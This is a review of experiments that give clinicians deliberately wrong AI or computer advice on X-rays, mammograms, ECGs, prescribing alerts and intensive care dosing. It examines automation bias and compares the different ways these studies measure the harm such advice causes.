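# Experiments exposing clinicians to deliberately erroneous AI advice

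## What these experiments do and how they measure harm

Hospitals that use artificial intelligence (AI) to help diagnose or treat patients usually leave the final decision to a clinician, who then has to notice when the AI is wrong. To test how well clinicians do this, researchers have given doctors, nurse practitioners and others patient cases with deliberately incorrect AI advice, known here as planted errors. These experiments have covered chest X-rays, mammograms, skin disease, intensive care and written case histories. The reported harm varies widely, partly because research teams measure it differently.

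Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, ran a typical experiment with 265 physicians in the United States and Canada. Participants recruited by email diagnosed eight patients in a web survey meant to take 10 to 15 minutes. Each case included a short clinical history, a chest X-ray that opened in a proper image viewer, and advice that listed findings and a primary diagnosis. Some participants read that the advice came from CHEST-AI, a "well-trained, deep-learning-based" model that performed as well as experts, while others read that it came from Dr. S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist with the same record. Participants then accepted the diagnosis, accepted it with a small change, or rejected it and typed another.

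CHEST-AI did not exist, and human experts wrote all the advice. Each participant received a wrong diagnosis on two of the eight cases, supported by plausible but made-up findings. The two cases varied between participants. Among the 138 radiologists, 28 percent rejected both wrong diagnoses and another 28 percent rejected neither. Among the 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine, 17 percent rejected both and 42 percent rejected neither. Radiologists must therefore have been right on about half of the cases with wrong advice, and the other physicians on about 38 percent. Both groups did roughly 40 percentage points better when the advice was correct. Labeling the advice as AI or human did not significantly affect accuracy. The scoring was generous because any rejection of a wrong diagnosis counted as a correct answer, whatever the physician typed instead.

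### Why researchers plant errors, and how

Researchers plant errors because waiting for an AI to make its own mistakes takes too long. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), a randomized trial, pathologists made 5,264 readings with AI help, and only 12 (0.2 percent) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer. At that rate, the 2,120 readings in the chest X-ray trial would have contained about five such events, too few to compare radiologists with any other group. By planting errors, Gaube and colleagues obtained 530 readings with wrong advice from the physicians in that trial.

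Errors made by a real AI also vary in how easy they are to spot. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, used no real AI because they wanted to control how many results were wrong and on which films. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays for signs of lung cancer. A thoracic radiologist on the research team had chosen the supposed AI result, "Normal" or "Abnormal", for every film and made 12 of them wrong. To keep the participants from guessing the purpose, the team told them that the study compared several AI programs. One participant doubted the story, and the team excluded that person from the analysis.

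The simplest way to plant an error is for researchers to write the advice themselves and present it as AI output ("purported AI" for short). Dratsch and colleagues did this with mammograms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) used written breast-imaging cases, each with a line giving a purported AI estimate of cancer risk as a percentage. Every case had a sound version and a wrong version, whose risk estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points.

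Researchers can also build a bad model on purpose. Jabbour and colleagues trained biased models, including one trained to rate pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Or researchers can take a real system and select cases it got wrong. The physicians in *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* read 16 written patient cases, and for eight of them the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses did not include the correct one.

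Whether researchers use an AI system's real mistakes or invent their own affects how hard the error is to catch. If they use real ones, they are limited to the mistakes the system made. How convincing an invented mistake is depends on the researchers, so Gaube and colleagues had six more radiologists check that the wrong advice was plausible.

### Automation bias

The worry behind these experiments is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. The idea comes from aviation research. People seem to do this partly to save effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an annotation experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra work.

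Erroneous AI advice can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error means acting on wrong advice, for example reporting a tumor because the AI marked one. An omission error means missing something because the AI did not point it out. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with 120 senior medical students and simulated prescribing software, counted the two separately. In the simplest scenarios, incorrect software raised omission errors (prescribing mistakes that the students failed to notice) by 33.3 percent compared with no software. The rate of commission errors, where students accepted a false alert, was 65.8 percent. The two kinds are harder to separate with image-reading AI. If the AI labels a film "Normal" when it shows a cancer, it has both failed to flag the cancer and given wrong advice.

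A clinician who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice might have been wrong anyway, so the error alone isn't evidence of automation bias. When Bernstein and colleagues showed radiologists eight healthy films with a false AI result of "Abnormal", the radiologists asked for a follow-up CT scan in 80.5 to 86.0 percent of readings, depending on how the team presented the AI. They had asked for one in 51.4 percent of readings of the same films without AI. More than half of the mistaken requests would therefore have happened without the AI.

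### Three ways to get a drop

Suppose some clinicians get 70 percent of cases right with no advice, 90 percent with correct advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. These numbers are invented. Depending on what a research team compares, the same clinicians yield three different drops in accuracy:

| Comparison | Arithmetic | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice against correct advice | 90 − 50 | 40 points |
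| Wrong advice against no advice | 70 − 50 | 20 points |
| A group with wrong advice on 2 of 8 cases against a group with no wrong advice | 90 − 80 | 10 points |

The 80 in the last row is the average over all eight cases, (6 × 90 + 2 × 50) / 8.

Only the 20-point figure matches what most people would mean by harm: how much worse clinicians do than if they had worked alone. The 40-point figure adds to this the help that correct advice would have given. The 10-point figure depends on how many errors the researchers chose to plant. With four wrong cases out of eight it would be 20 points, and with eight it would be 40, though nothing about the clinicians had changed. (All this assumes that an error on one case does not alter how a clinician treats advice on the next. It may well do so, since somebody who has just caught a blatant mistake has reason to doubt the good advice that follows.)

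A group comparison can hide the harm completely. In the study of ten-item diagnosis lists, 11 physicians had the AI's lists and 11 worked without them. Half of the lists lacked the right diagnosis. Under the invented numbers, both groups would average 70 percent, and the AI would look harmless unless the researchers separately scored the eight cases where the list lacked the right diagnosis.

The radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' trial scored close to the invented 90 percent with correct advice and 50 percent with wrong advice. The trial has no counterpart to the invented 70 percent for unaided reading, because nobody read the films without advice. Wrong advice lowered the radiologists' score by about 5 points if they would have got 55 percent right alone, and by about 35 if they would have got 85 percent. Either is plausible, since some of the films showed disease behind the heart or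 at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss it. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left out an unaided condition because they considered checking someone's answer a different task from producing one. That is a fair reason given their main question, which was whether physicians treat AI advice differently from human advice, but it means the 40-point gap doesn't measure how much harm the wrong advice did.

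Bernstein and colleagues measured an unaided baseline with the same readers and films. Of the four cancers that the sham AI labeled normal, the radiologists missed 2.7 percent without AI and between 20.7 and 33.0 percent with the wrong result. That is a large increase, but with four films and five readers, there were only 20 readings per condition. The Michigan trial had 457 clinicians, whose accuracy was about 73 percent unaided and 11.3 points lower with the biased models.

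Many studies of clinicians and AI don't compare clinicians with and without AI. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found no such comparison in 54 of the 140 studies they reviewed in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*. In *Augmentation or erosion*, a critical review, Sánchez (2026) treats results from trials without the necessary comparison group as useful only for generating hypotheses.

### Recording the first answer

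Gaube and colleagues showed physicians the advice before the physicians gave any answer. This advice-first design cannot show whether a particular physician changed an answer. In a judgment-first design, the clinician records an answer, sees the advice, and then answers again.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave physicians deliberately unsafe AI advice in a mock hospital ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive care physicians examined six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and prescribed fluids and a blood-pressure drug for the next hour. The physician then saw an AI recommendation and prescribed again. For two of the six patients, the recommendation was dangerously high or low. The first recommendation was always safe, to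 establish some trust in the system.

When clinicians record an answer before seeing the AI's advice, researchers can count how often wrong advice overturns a right answer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. They put the rate of these reversals at about 7 percent. Some answers would presumably have changed over two weeks without any AI, so a few of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography experiment, accuracy rose by 13.4 points from first to final answer when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect.

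Whether clinicians see the advice before or after assessing the case may change the result. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians normally ask a colleague after looking at a case themselves, and that showing them an answer from the start could lead them to look for evidence that confirms it. If so, experiments that show the advice first will tend to find more harm.

For answers that are numbers, such as a dose or a probability, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

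$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a physician plans to give 100 ml of fluid an hour, the AI recommends 300, and the physician settles on 150. The weight of advice is (150 − 100) / (300 − 100) = 0.25, so the physician moved a quarter of the way toward the advice. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means complete adoption. A final rate of 80 would give −0.1, a small move away from the advice. When the first answer already equals the advice, the formula divides by zero and the case is excluded. People typically move about 30 percent of the way toward outside advice, according to earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues. General practitioners using an AI to assess cancer risk moved further, about 54 percent of the way on average.

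The formula does not account for the quality of the advice or its distance from the physician's initial dose. A physician who starts at 100 ml and gives the advice a weight of 0.25 moves to 150 ml if the recommendation is 300 ml, and to 350 ml if it is 1,100 ml. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in weight between safe and unsafe recommendations. But physicians said they would stop the AI from giving the dose automatically for 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which the team concedes may have made them easier to reject.

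### Expertise and explanations

"Expert" means different things in different studies. Gaube and colleagues defined it by specialty, so a radiologist counts as a task expert on chest X-rays and an emergency physician with twenty years' experience does not. Festor and colleagues divided intensive care physicians at five years of experience. The Michigan team gave the same task to hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Dusunceli Atman and colleagues compared radiology residents early and late in training, but everyone in the senior group had finished a breast-imaging rotation, so the comparison doesn't separate years of training from specialized practice.

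In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, Bruun, White and colleagues (2022) asked 283 palliative care clinicians to estimate a patient's chance of surviving two weeks, before and after seeing an estimate from a real prognostic algorithm. Doctors gave the advice a weight of 0.34, nurses 0.39 and other professions 0.50. Total years of experience made little difference (0.38 for those with fifteen or more, 0.36 for the rest). Because the advice contained no planted errors, the trial provides evidence about how far clinicians shift their estimates, but not about whether they catch mistakes.

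Many of the experiments also show an explanation, which here means anything displayed with the AI's answer to justify it. The main kinds are:

- a heat map, which colors the parts of an image that counted most toward the model's answer;
- a box drawn around the suspicious area;
- similar past cases, usually from the data used to train the model;
- a ranking of the patient's measurements by how much each contributed;
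- a predicted outcome, such as the change in the risk of death if the clinician follows the advice;
- a written rationale.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes how an explanation should protect a clinician from a planted error. The clinician sees the bad advice, reads the explanation, finds a flaw in it or nothing that would justify such odd advice, and rejects the advice. Each step can fail. The paper cites an experiment with non-clinicians in which advice had more influence when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. People may have taken the presence of an explanation as a reason to trust the answer.

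## Wrong computer readings before deep learning

Clinicians received wrong advice from computers well before deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples and underlies most current medical AI. Electrocardiogram (ECG) machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, printed a suggested diagnosis with the tracing. Screening software marked mammograms, and prescribing software raised alerts about dangerous drugs. Researchers tested what clinicians did when each of these systems was wrong.

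### Electrocardiograms

In *Computer Decision Support as a Source of Interpretation Error* (2003), Tsai, Fridsma and Gatti had 30 internal medicine residents (qualified doctors still in training) read ECGs with and without the computer's interpretation. Seeing the interpretation raised the residents' accuracy from 53 to 68 percent when the computer was right. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell from 57 to 48 percent, though that fall could have been due to chance. The effect was clearer in how often residents gave the same wrong answer as the computer, which was 68 percent of the time when they could see its interpretation and 35 percent when they could not. About half of the answers that seemed to follow the computer's error would therefore have been given anyway, as with the needless CT requests in Bernstein and colleagues' experiment.

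An experiment that asks clinicians only for a diagnosis can also miss harm caused by changes in treatment. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* (2009), 105 residents at teaching conferences heard a short case and took a handout from a concealed stack. All the handouts showed the same ECG, and some added a false computer reading of acute ischemia, meaning the heart muscle was short of blood. The false reading made no significant difference to how residents interpreted the tracing. But 30 percent of those who saw it recommended revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through blocked arteries, compared with 10 percent of the others. Even among residents who called the tracing ischemic, the figures were 54 and 25 percent. Perhaps the matching computer reading made them more confident in a diagnosis they would have reached alone,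 and so more willing to act on it. The study used only one tracing, so it can't show how common this effect is.

*The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals* (2017) tested 15 junior fellows in cardiology and 15 fellows from other branches of internal medicine. They read 100 ECGs with no suggested diagnosis, with one suggestion (deliberately wrong half the time), and with four suggestions, one of which was always right. A correct single suggestion raised accuracy, and a wrong one lowered it substantially. The fellows' confidence was only weakly related to whether they were right. *Automation Bias in Medicine* (2018) analyzed 9,000 ECG readings by cardiology and other fellows. Thirty people reading 100 ECGs three times would produce the same number, so the two papers may describe the same experiment. If the rounds ran in the order listed, the fellows had already read each ECG once before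 they saw a wrong suggestion, which makes the drop in accuracy more striking.

Physicians miss some of these errors in practice. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* followed up 988 Swedish primary care patients in whom software had diagnosed one of these two heart rhythm disorders. The software was wrong for 89 of them. Physicians failed to correct 36 of the errors, and 12 patients received blood thinners they did not need. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* reports that physicians changed about 30 percent of the automated readings of 159,630 hospital ECGs. Physicians with under 15 years of experience changed 24.7 percent, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5 percent, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4 percent. A change isn't necessarily a correction, so these rates are weak evidence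 of who caught more errors.

### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software has a narrower job than an ECG program. It marks suspicious areas so that the reader looks at them again, and the reader decides whether they are cancer. Fewer than 1 percent of the women in a breast screening program have cancer, and readers working through large numbers of films sometimes miss a case. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* cites earlier reviews in which 16 to 27 percent of interval cancers (those found between screening rounds) had left a visible abnormality on the previous films.

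One early product, R2 ImageChecker, marked around 90 percent of cancers in its evaluations but placed an average of two marks on every case. In routine screening, nearly all the marks were therefore on healthy tissue, and readers had to get used to dismissing them. Films without marks were rarer and more informative.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, examined what readers did when ImageChecker missed a cancer. They assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places on 11, and left 9 without any mark. The software had made these mistakes itself, but the team chose cases so that mistakes were far more common than usual. The 20 readers included 12 radiologists. All 20 had used the software in an earlier trial, where it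 missed about 30 percent of cancers, and nobody told them that it would miss two-thirds in this study.

They recalled only 52 percent of the women with cancer for further tests, a figure so low that the team wondered whether the films were simply too hard. To find out, it recruited 19 other readers to go through the same films without CAD. The percentages of correct decisions were:

| Films | With CAD | Without CAD |
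|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked correctly (10) | 81 | 90 |
| Cancers marked in the wrong place (11) | 53 | 66 |
| Cancers with no mark (9) | 21 | 46 |
| Normal films with marks (12) | 92 | 87 |
| Normal films with no mark (18) | 94 | 88 |

The gap was widest for unmarked cancers. Six unaided readers recalled one cancer that nobody in the CAD group recalled, and four recalled another. Six senior readers judged several of the tumors invisible even when told where each one was. But after the team removed six such cancers, the CAD group still found only 33 percent of the remaining unmarked ones, compared with 54 percent for the unaided group.

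The first row of the table casts doubt on the idea that missing marks did all the damage. Readers with CAD also found fewer of the correctly marked cancers, by 9 points (not statistically significant), and they called back fewer healthy women. A group that was more reluctant to recall anybody would produce both results. The team couldn't randomize readers between the groups because it thought of the second group only after seeing the first one's results. If the 9-point gap reflects a difference between the groups, missing marks explain about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers. They may explain less, since correct marks should have helped the readers with CAD and narrowed that gap. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) describes CAD errors as making readers miss cancers "they had read correctly unaided", but no reader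 in this experiment saw the films both with and without CAD.

Even so, the readers had good reason to find an unmarked film reassuring. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, only one or two cancers had no mark, along with 6 to 11 normal cases. In the new set, 9 of the 27 unmarked cases were cancers, so the absence of marks was a less reliable sign that a case was normal. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a reader may search an unmarked film less thoroughly, or may notice something odd and dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. In the second case the reader is using CAD to help with the diagnosis, which was not its purpose. Some readers seem not to have noticed how many cancers the software was now missing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it missed the same proportion as in the earlier trial, and five thought the marks were more useful than before because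 fewer were distracting.

### How an average can hide the harm

In the earlier trial, 50 readers each examined 180 cases, including 60 cancers, once with CAD and once without, at least a week apart. The trial found no significant effect of CAD. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed the data in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* to see whether CAD had helped some readers and hurt others.

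They scored each reader's unaided skill as

$$\text{discriminating ability} = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalled and specificity the share of healthy women the reader did not recall. Somebody who recalls 80 percent of the cancers and 20 percent of the healthy women scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Somebody who recalls people at random scores 0. The real readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76. The difficulty of a cancer was the share of readers who missed it without CAD. A statistical model then estimated, for each combination of skill and difficulty, how much CAD changed the chance of a recall.

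The team used the model to divide the readers and the cancers into groups, then examined the raw decisions. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the 6 strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. An overall average hides this difference because the groups are so unequal in size. The weaker readers made 44 × 45 = 1,980 readings of easy cancers, so a gain of 1.6 points is about 32 extra cancers found. The strongest readers made 6 × 15 = 90 readings of hard ones, so a loss of 14.5 points is about 13 cancers. If nothing else changed, the net result is 19 more cancers found in 3,000 readings, or 0.6 of a percentage point, which is too small for a trial of this size to detect.

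The loss among the strongest readers is the most famous part of the result, but also the shakier part. The comparison involves different cancers as well as different readers, so it does not show that weaker readers were safe on the hard films. The team drew its dividing lines after seeing where the effects were largest, and it called the analysis exploratory. Picking the six best performers from one session and then measuring them in another is also a problem, because some of their lead will have been luck that doesn't carry over. Without CAD, these six found 40 percent of the hard cancers and the other readers found 29 percent. With CAD, the six found about 26 percent, which is close to the other readers' unaided rate and roughly what would be expected if the six's lead on those films had been entirely luck.

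Povyakalo and colleagues considered this and thought it unlikely to matter much, because readers' overall scores did not correlate significantly with the share of cancers they found. But the correlation only just missed significance (p = 0.08), so it is weak support for their view. When they analyzed decisions separately for correctly and incorrectly marked cancers, they found no significant effect in either group. The reanalysis gives good reason to look beyond the average, but much weaker evidence that CAD hinders the best readers in particular.

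The software's accuracy is less open to dispute. It had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so it was least useful on the films where readers most needed help.

CAD could also lead readers to recall more women. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read films from 120 women, 31 of whom later turned out to have cancer. With CAD they identified the cancer in 42.1 percent of readings, up from 32.2 percent, although the software had marked only about half of the cancers. Recalls of women without cancer also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent, and all 19 radiologists recalled more people. The software put an average of 2.8 marks on each case, which apparently made readers more suspicious. Alberdi and colleagues' readers, who saw many unmarked films, recalled fewer people than the unaided group.

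### Alerts in prescribing software

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* avoided the problem of mismatched groups by putting each of its 120 medical students through every condition. They prescribed for nine invented patients, three with no alerts, three with correct alerts and three with faulty ones. Each patient's list held three or eight drugs, and one of them was dangerous for that patient. In the faulty condition, the software gave no alert for the dangerous drug and raised a false one about a safe drug. The percentages of scenarios with each mistake were:

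| Mistake | No alerts | Correct alerts | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing the dangerous drug (omission error) | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 |
| Leaving out a safe drug (commission error) | 7.4 | 5.3 | 64.3 |

The instructions warned the students that alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open directly from the alert. Longer drug lists and interruptions did not significantly change how often the faulty alerts misled them. Some students also overrode correct alerts, often because the patient was already taking the drug.

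These numbers allow a rough estimate of how bad such software would have to be before students were better off without it. Counting only omission errors, it would have to be faulty in about 59 percent of scenarios. Counting both kinds of mistake equally, the figure drops to about 33 percent. (This assumes that students would trust the alerts just as much at any error rate, and that leaving out a useful drug is as bad as prescribing a dangerous one. Neither is very likely.)

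*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* probably exaggerates the commission errors. Students were told to handle any suspected error by leaving the drug out, so obeying a false alert was the easy, cautious choice, and no real patient went untreated. The omission errors are also hard to interpret, because the missing alert always came with a false one, which may have drawn attention away from the real danger or satisfied students that they had found the problem. The students missed about half of the dangerous drugs on their own, and experienced prescribers might have needed the alerts less.

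Before deep learning, researchers had already produced both omission and commission errors in clinical tasks, and had some evidence that the same software affected readers differently. But the CAD and prescribing programs did not name a disease. A reader who follows a misplaced mark still has to look at the tissue and decide what it is, whereas a reader given a diagnosis can adopt it. The ECG programs did offer diagnoses, but those experiments tested residents and fellows, not senior specialists.

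*The message matters* later replaced CAD's marks with a message stating whether a cancer was present. Participants reported more nonexistent cancers when the message wrongly indicated one, and missed more real cancers when it indicated none. They relied on the messages more when every mammogram had one than when only some did. Dratsch and colleagues studied the same question with radiologists, giving them a suggested rating for each mammogram.

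## Radiologists given wrong AI suggestions

Radiologists classify mammograms with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). Category 1 means no findings, and category 2 means a benign finding. Category 3 means a finding is probably benign and usually leads to another scan within months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suggestive of cancer) usually lead to a biopsy. An AI that suggests a category therefore also suggests whether the patient needs another scan or a biopsy, which CAD's marks did not.

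### Suggested ratings for mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table also includes the readers' average experience with mammograms, which is taken from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*.

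| Readers | Time reading mammograms | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | nearly 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

(Five readers rating 12 mammograms each can't average 45.5 percent. All three figures in the last column fit 11 wrong cases, so the team may have dropped one from the analysis.)

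When the AI suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced radiologists did about as well as random guessing among five categories. The moderately experienced group had only eight more months of mammography experience and scored 5 percentage points higher. The very experienced group had almost ten years more experience than the moderately experienced group and scored another 21 points higher, but still got more than half of these cases wrong.

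Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the drops of 60, 57 and 37 points are measured from scores with correct advice. This makes it hard to tell whether experience helped radiologists resist wrong advice. The three groups scored almost the same with correct suggestions, which must be partly because the suggestions gave the beginners answers they could not have reached alone. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 45 percent correctly by themselves and the very experienced ones 70 percent, then wrong advice lowered both groups' scores by about 25 points. In that case, experience made radiologists better at reading mammograms but no better at resisting the AI. These two baselines are invented, but the results do not rule them out.

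Even when the AI suggested the correct category, the radiologists chose a different one about a fifth of the time. Neighboring categories are easy to confuse, and the percentages count every error equally, although moving a finding from 3 to 4 can turn a follow-up scan into a biopsy, while moving it from 4 to 5 changes much less. The team also calculated a "degree of bias". For suggestions that were too high, it averaged 4.0 among inexperienced readers, 2.4 among moderately experienced ones and 1.2 among the very experienced, so inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow such suggestions.

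The ten correct suggestions at the start probably made the wrong ones more persuasive. Suppose a radiologist with no prior opinion of the AI sees it get ten out of ten right. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a short record, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which puts the error rate at 1/12, or about 8 percent. In the next 40 cases it was actually 30 percent. The radiologists had fair evidence about a system that then became much worse. (This assumes they could tell that the first ten suggestions were right, which may be asking a lot of somebody with five months' experience.)

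A high error rate could also have the opposite effect, by giving readers more chances to become suspicious, but there is little sign that they did. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that both inexperienced and experienced readers got faster during the experiment. Suspicious readers would probably have slowed down, although practice alone speeds people up.

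The inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median score of 9 out of 10 and their own skill a median of 2. Anyone who believes both has good reason to follow the AI. Its suggestions also came with a heat map, which readers could switch off. The heat map may have made the wrong suggestions more convincing, but the study had no comparison condition without it.

A 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan used smaller errors. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI whose recommendations the team had shifted by one category in 30 percent of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive*. When the advice came first, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 65 of 180 readings (36.1 percent). The least experienced pair followed it in 41.7 percent of readings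 and the most experienced pair in 30.0 percent, a difference of only 7 readings in each pair's 60.

These rates look much better than those of Dratsch and colleagues partly because the two studies counted errors differently. Pesapane's team counted only answers that followed the altered advice, while Dratsch and colleagues counted every incorrect rating, including mistakes unrelated to the suggestion. Pesapane's readers had also read all 200 mammograms unaided at least a month earlier and may have remembered some of them.

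### Radiologists compared with other physicians

In Gaube and colleagues' trial, two of eight chest X-rays came with a wrong diagnosis. The gap between correct and wrong advice was slightly wider for radiologists (40.1 points) than for internal and emergency medicine physicians (37.5), so on this measure expertise in the task did not protect against wrong advice.

The measure is misleading here, because what counted was whether the physician accepted or rejected the suggested diagnosis. Somebody who accepted everything would score 100 percent with correct advice and 0 with wrong advice, a drop of 100 points. Somebody who tossed a coin would score 50 percent on both and show no drop. It is more useful to ask how often each group accepted good and bad advice, which can be worked out from the published results:

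| Physicians | Accepted correct advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (138) | 90% | 50% | 41 points |
| Internal and emergency medicine (127) | 75% | 62% | 13 points |

(The differences use unrounded figures.) The radiologists accepted a lot of wrong advice, but they were much better than the other physicians at telling wrong advice from correct advice. The other physicians' drop looked similar only because they also rejected a quarter of the correct diagnoses. When rating advice quality on a seven-point scale, radiologists rated wrong advice about 1 point lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it about 0.4 points lower.

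Gaube and colleagues conclude that some physicians were consistently susceptible to wrong advice, because some missed both of the wrong diagnoses they were given and others rejected both. Two cases per person are too few to show that. If every radiologist had a 50 percent chance of catching each error, a quarter would miss both and a quarter would catch both, close to the actual 27.5 and 28.3 percent. If the other physicians each had a 38 percent chance, 39 percent would miss both and 14 percent would catch both, and the actual figures were 41.7 and 17.3 percent. Some physicians may be unusually trusting, but chance alone would produce most of this spread. That would also explain why none of the personal characteristics in the analysis, including years of practice and attitude toward AI, predicted who would be misled. More experienced radiologists were, however, more accurate overall.

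Labeling the advice as AI or human did not significantly affect accuracy, but radiologists rated the same advice about half a point lower when they thought it came from an AI. The other physicians' ratings did not clearly differ. The radiologists' lower opinion of the AI therefore did not help them reject its errors. The difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or the radiologists may have given the answers they thought people expected. Surveys of whether clinicians trust AI may therefore be a poor guide to how they will use its advice.

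This result also casts doubt on the name "automation bias". If physicians follow a mistaken radiologist as readily as a mistaken machine, the experiment may be measuring how people respond to any confident second opinion. But the researchers had described CHEST-AI and Dr. Johnson as equally accurate. The source could matter in a hospital where the software has a much better or worse reputation than the radiologists.

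Wrong advice misled physicians more in some cases than in others. Physicians did fairly well on one case with either kind of advice. Another was hard in both conditions, perhaps because overlapping ribs looked like a nodule. Accuracy differed most between correct and wrong advice in the two cases with disease behind the heart or at the top of the lungs. Gaube and colleagues think physicians could have found the correct answers (a hiatus hernia, air around the top of a lung and a broken rib) by adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image. People filling in a short web survey to enter a raffle have less reason to do this than a radiologist reporting on a real patient, so the trial may overestimate how often radiologists would miss such errors in practice.

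### An unaided baseline, and AI results on the record

Bernstein and colleagues' much smaller experiment did have an unaided baseline. The five radiologists in the analysis read all 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions. The first session had no AI. In the next two, the researchers said they would keep the AI's results in the patient's file in one session and delete them in the other, in either order. In the final session the results stayed on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area whenever the AI result was "Abnormal". An experimenter on a video call read each AI result aloud, and the same 12 results were wrong in every AI session.

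| Session | Cancers missed when the AI result was "Normal" (4 films) | Needless CT requests when it was "Abnormal" (8 films) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result stays on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result stays on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The rise in missed cancers is more serious for patients, but the false alarms reduced correct answers by a larger share. Without AI, the radiologists correctly decided against a CT scan in 48.6 percent of readings of the eight healthy films. With a false "Abnormal" result that would stay on file, they did so in only 14 percent, a drop of about 71 percent. The equivalent drop for the four cancers was about 31 percent. A needless scan usually does less harm than a missed cancer, so an unsure radiologist has some reason to go along with a false alarm.

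Bernstein and colleagues argue that their results probably understate the problem, because they planted errors on films that radiologists were likely to read correctly. Radiologists may well be harder to mislead on easy films, but these films also leave more room for wrong advice to cause errors. If radiologists always miss a certain cancer on their own, wrong advice can't make them miss it more often. The radiologists also got about half of their readings of the eight healthy films wrong without AI, so those films were not easy.

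The experiment also tested whether radiologists defer to AI more when its answer stays on the record. One of the researchers, Grayson Baird, told The Brown Daily Herald (2023) why this might worry them: a radiologist may be right to overrule the AI a hundred times, but the one time they are wrong will be in the patient's file. Later work by Bernstein's group suggests that this fear is reasonable. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and one over a missed abnormality in the chest. Bernstein concluded that radiologists who miss something the AI found could be worse off legally than if they had missed it without AI.

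The X-ray experiment provides only weak evidence that record-keeping changes radiologists' decisions. Keeping the result on file raised needless CT requests by 5.5 percentage points compared with deleting it (p = 0.03), or about 2 readings out of 40. It also raised missed cancers by 6.3 points, or about 1 reading out of 20, but that increase could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The radiologists knew they were in a study and that nobody could sue them over it. The pressure in a hospital could be considerably stronger, but this experiment can't show by how much.

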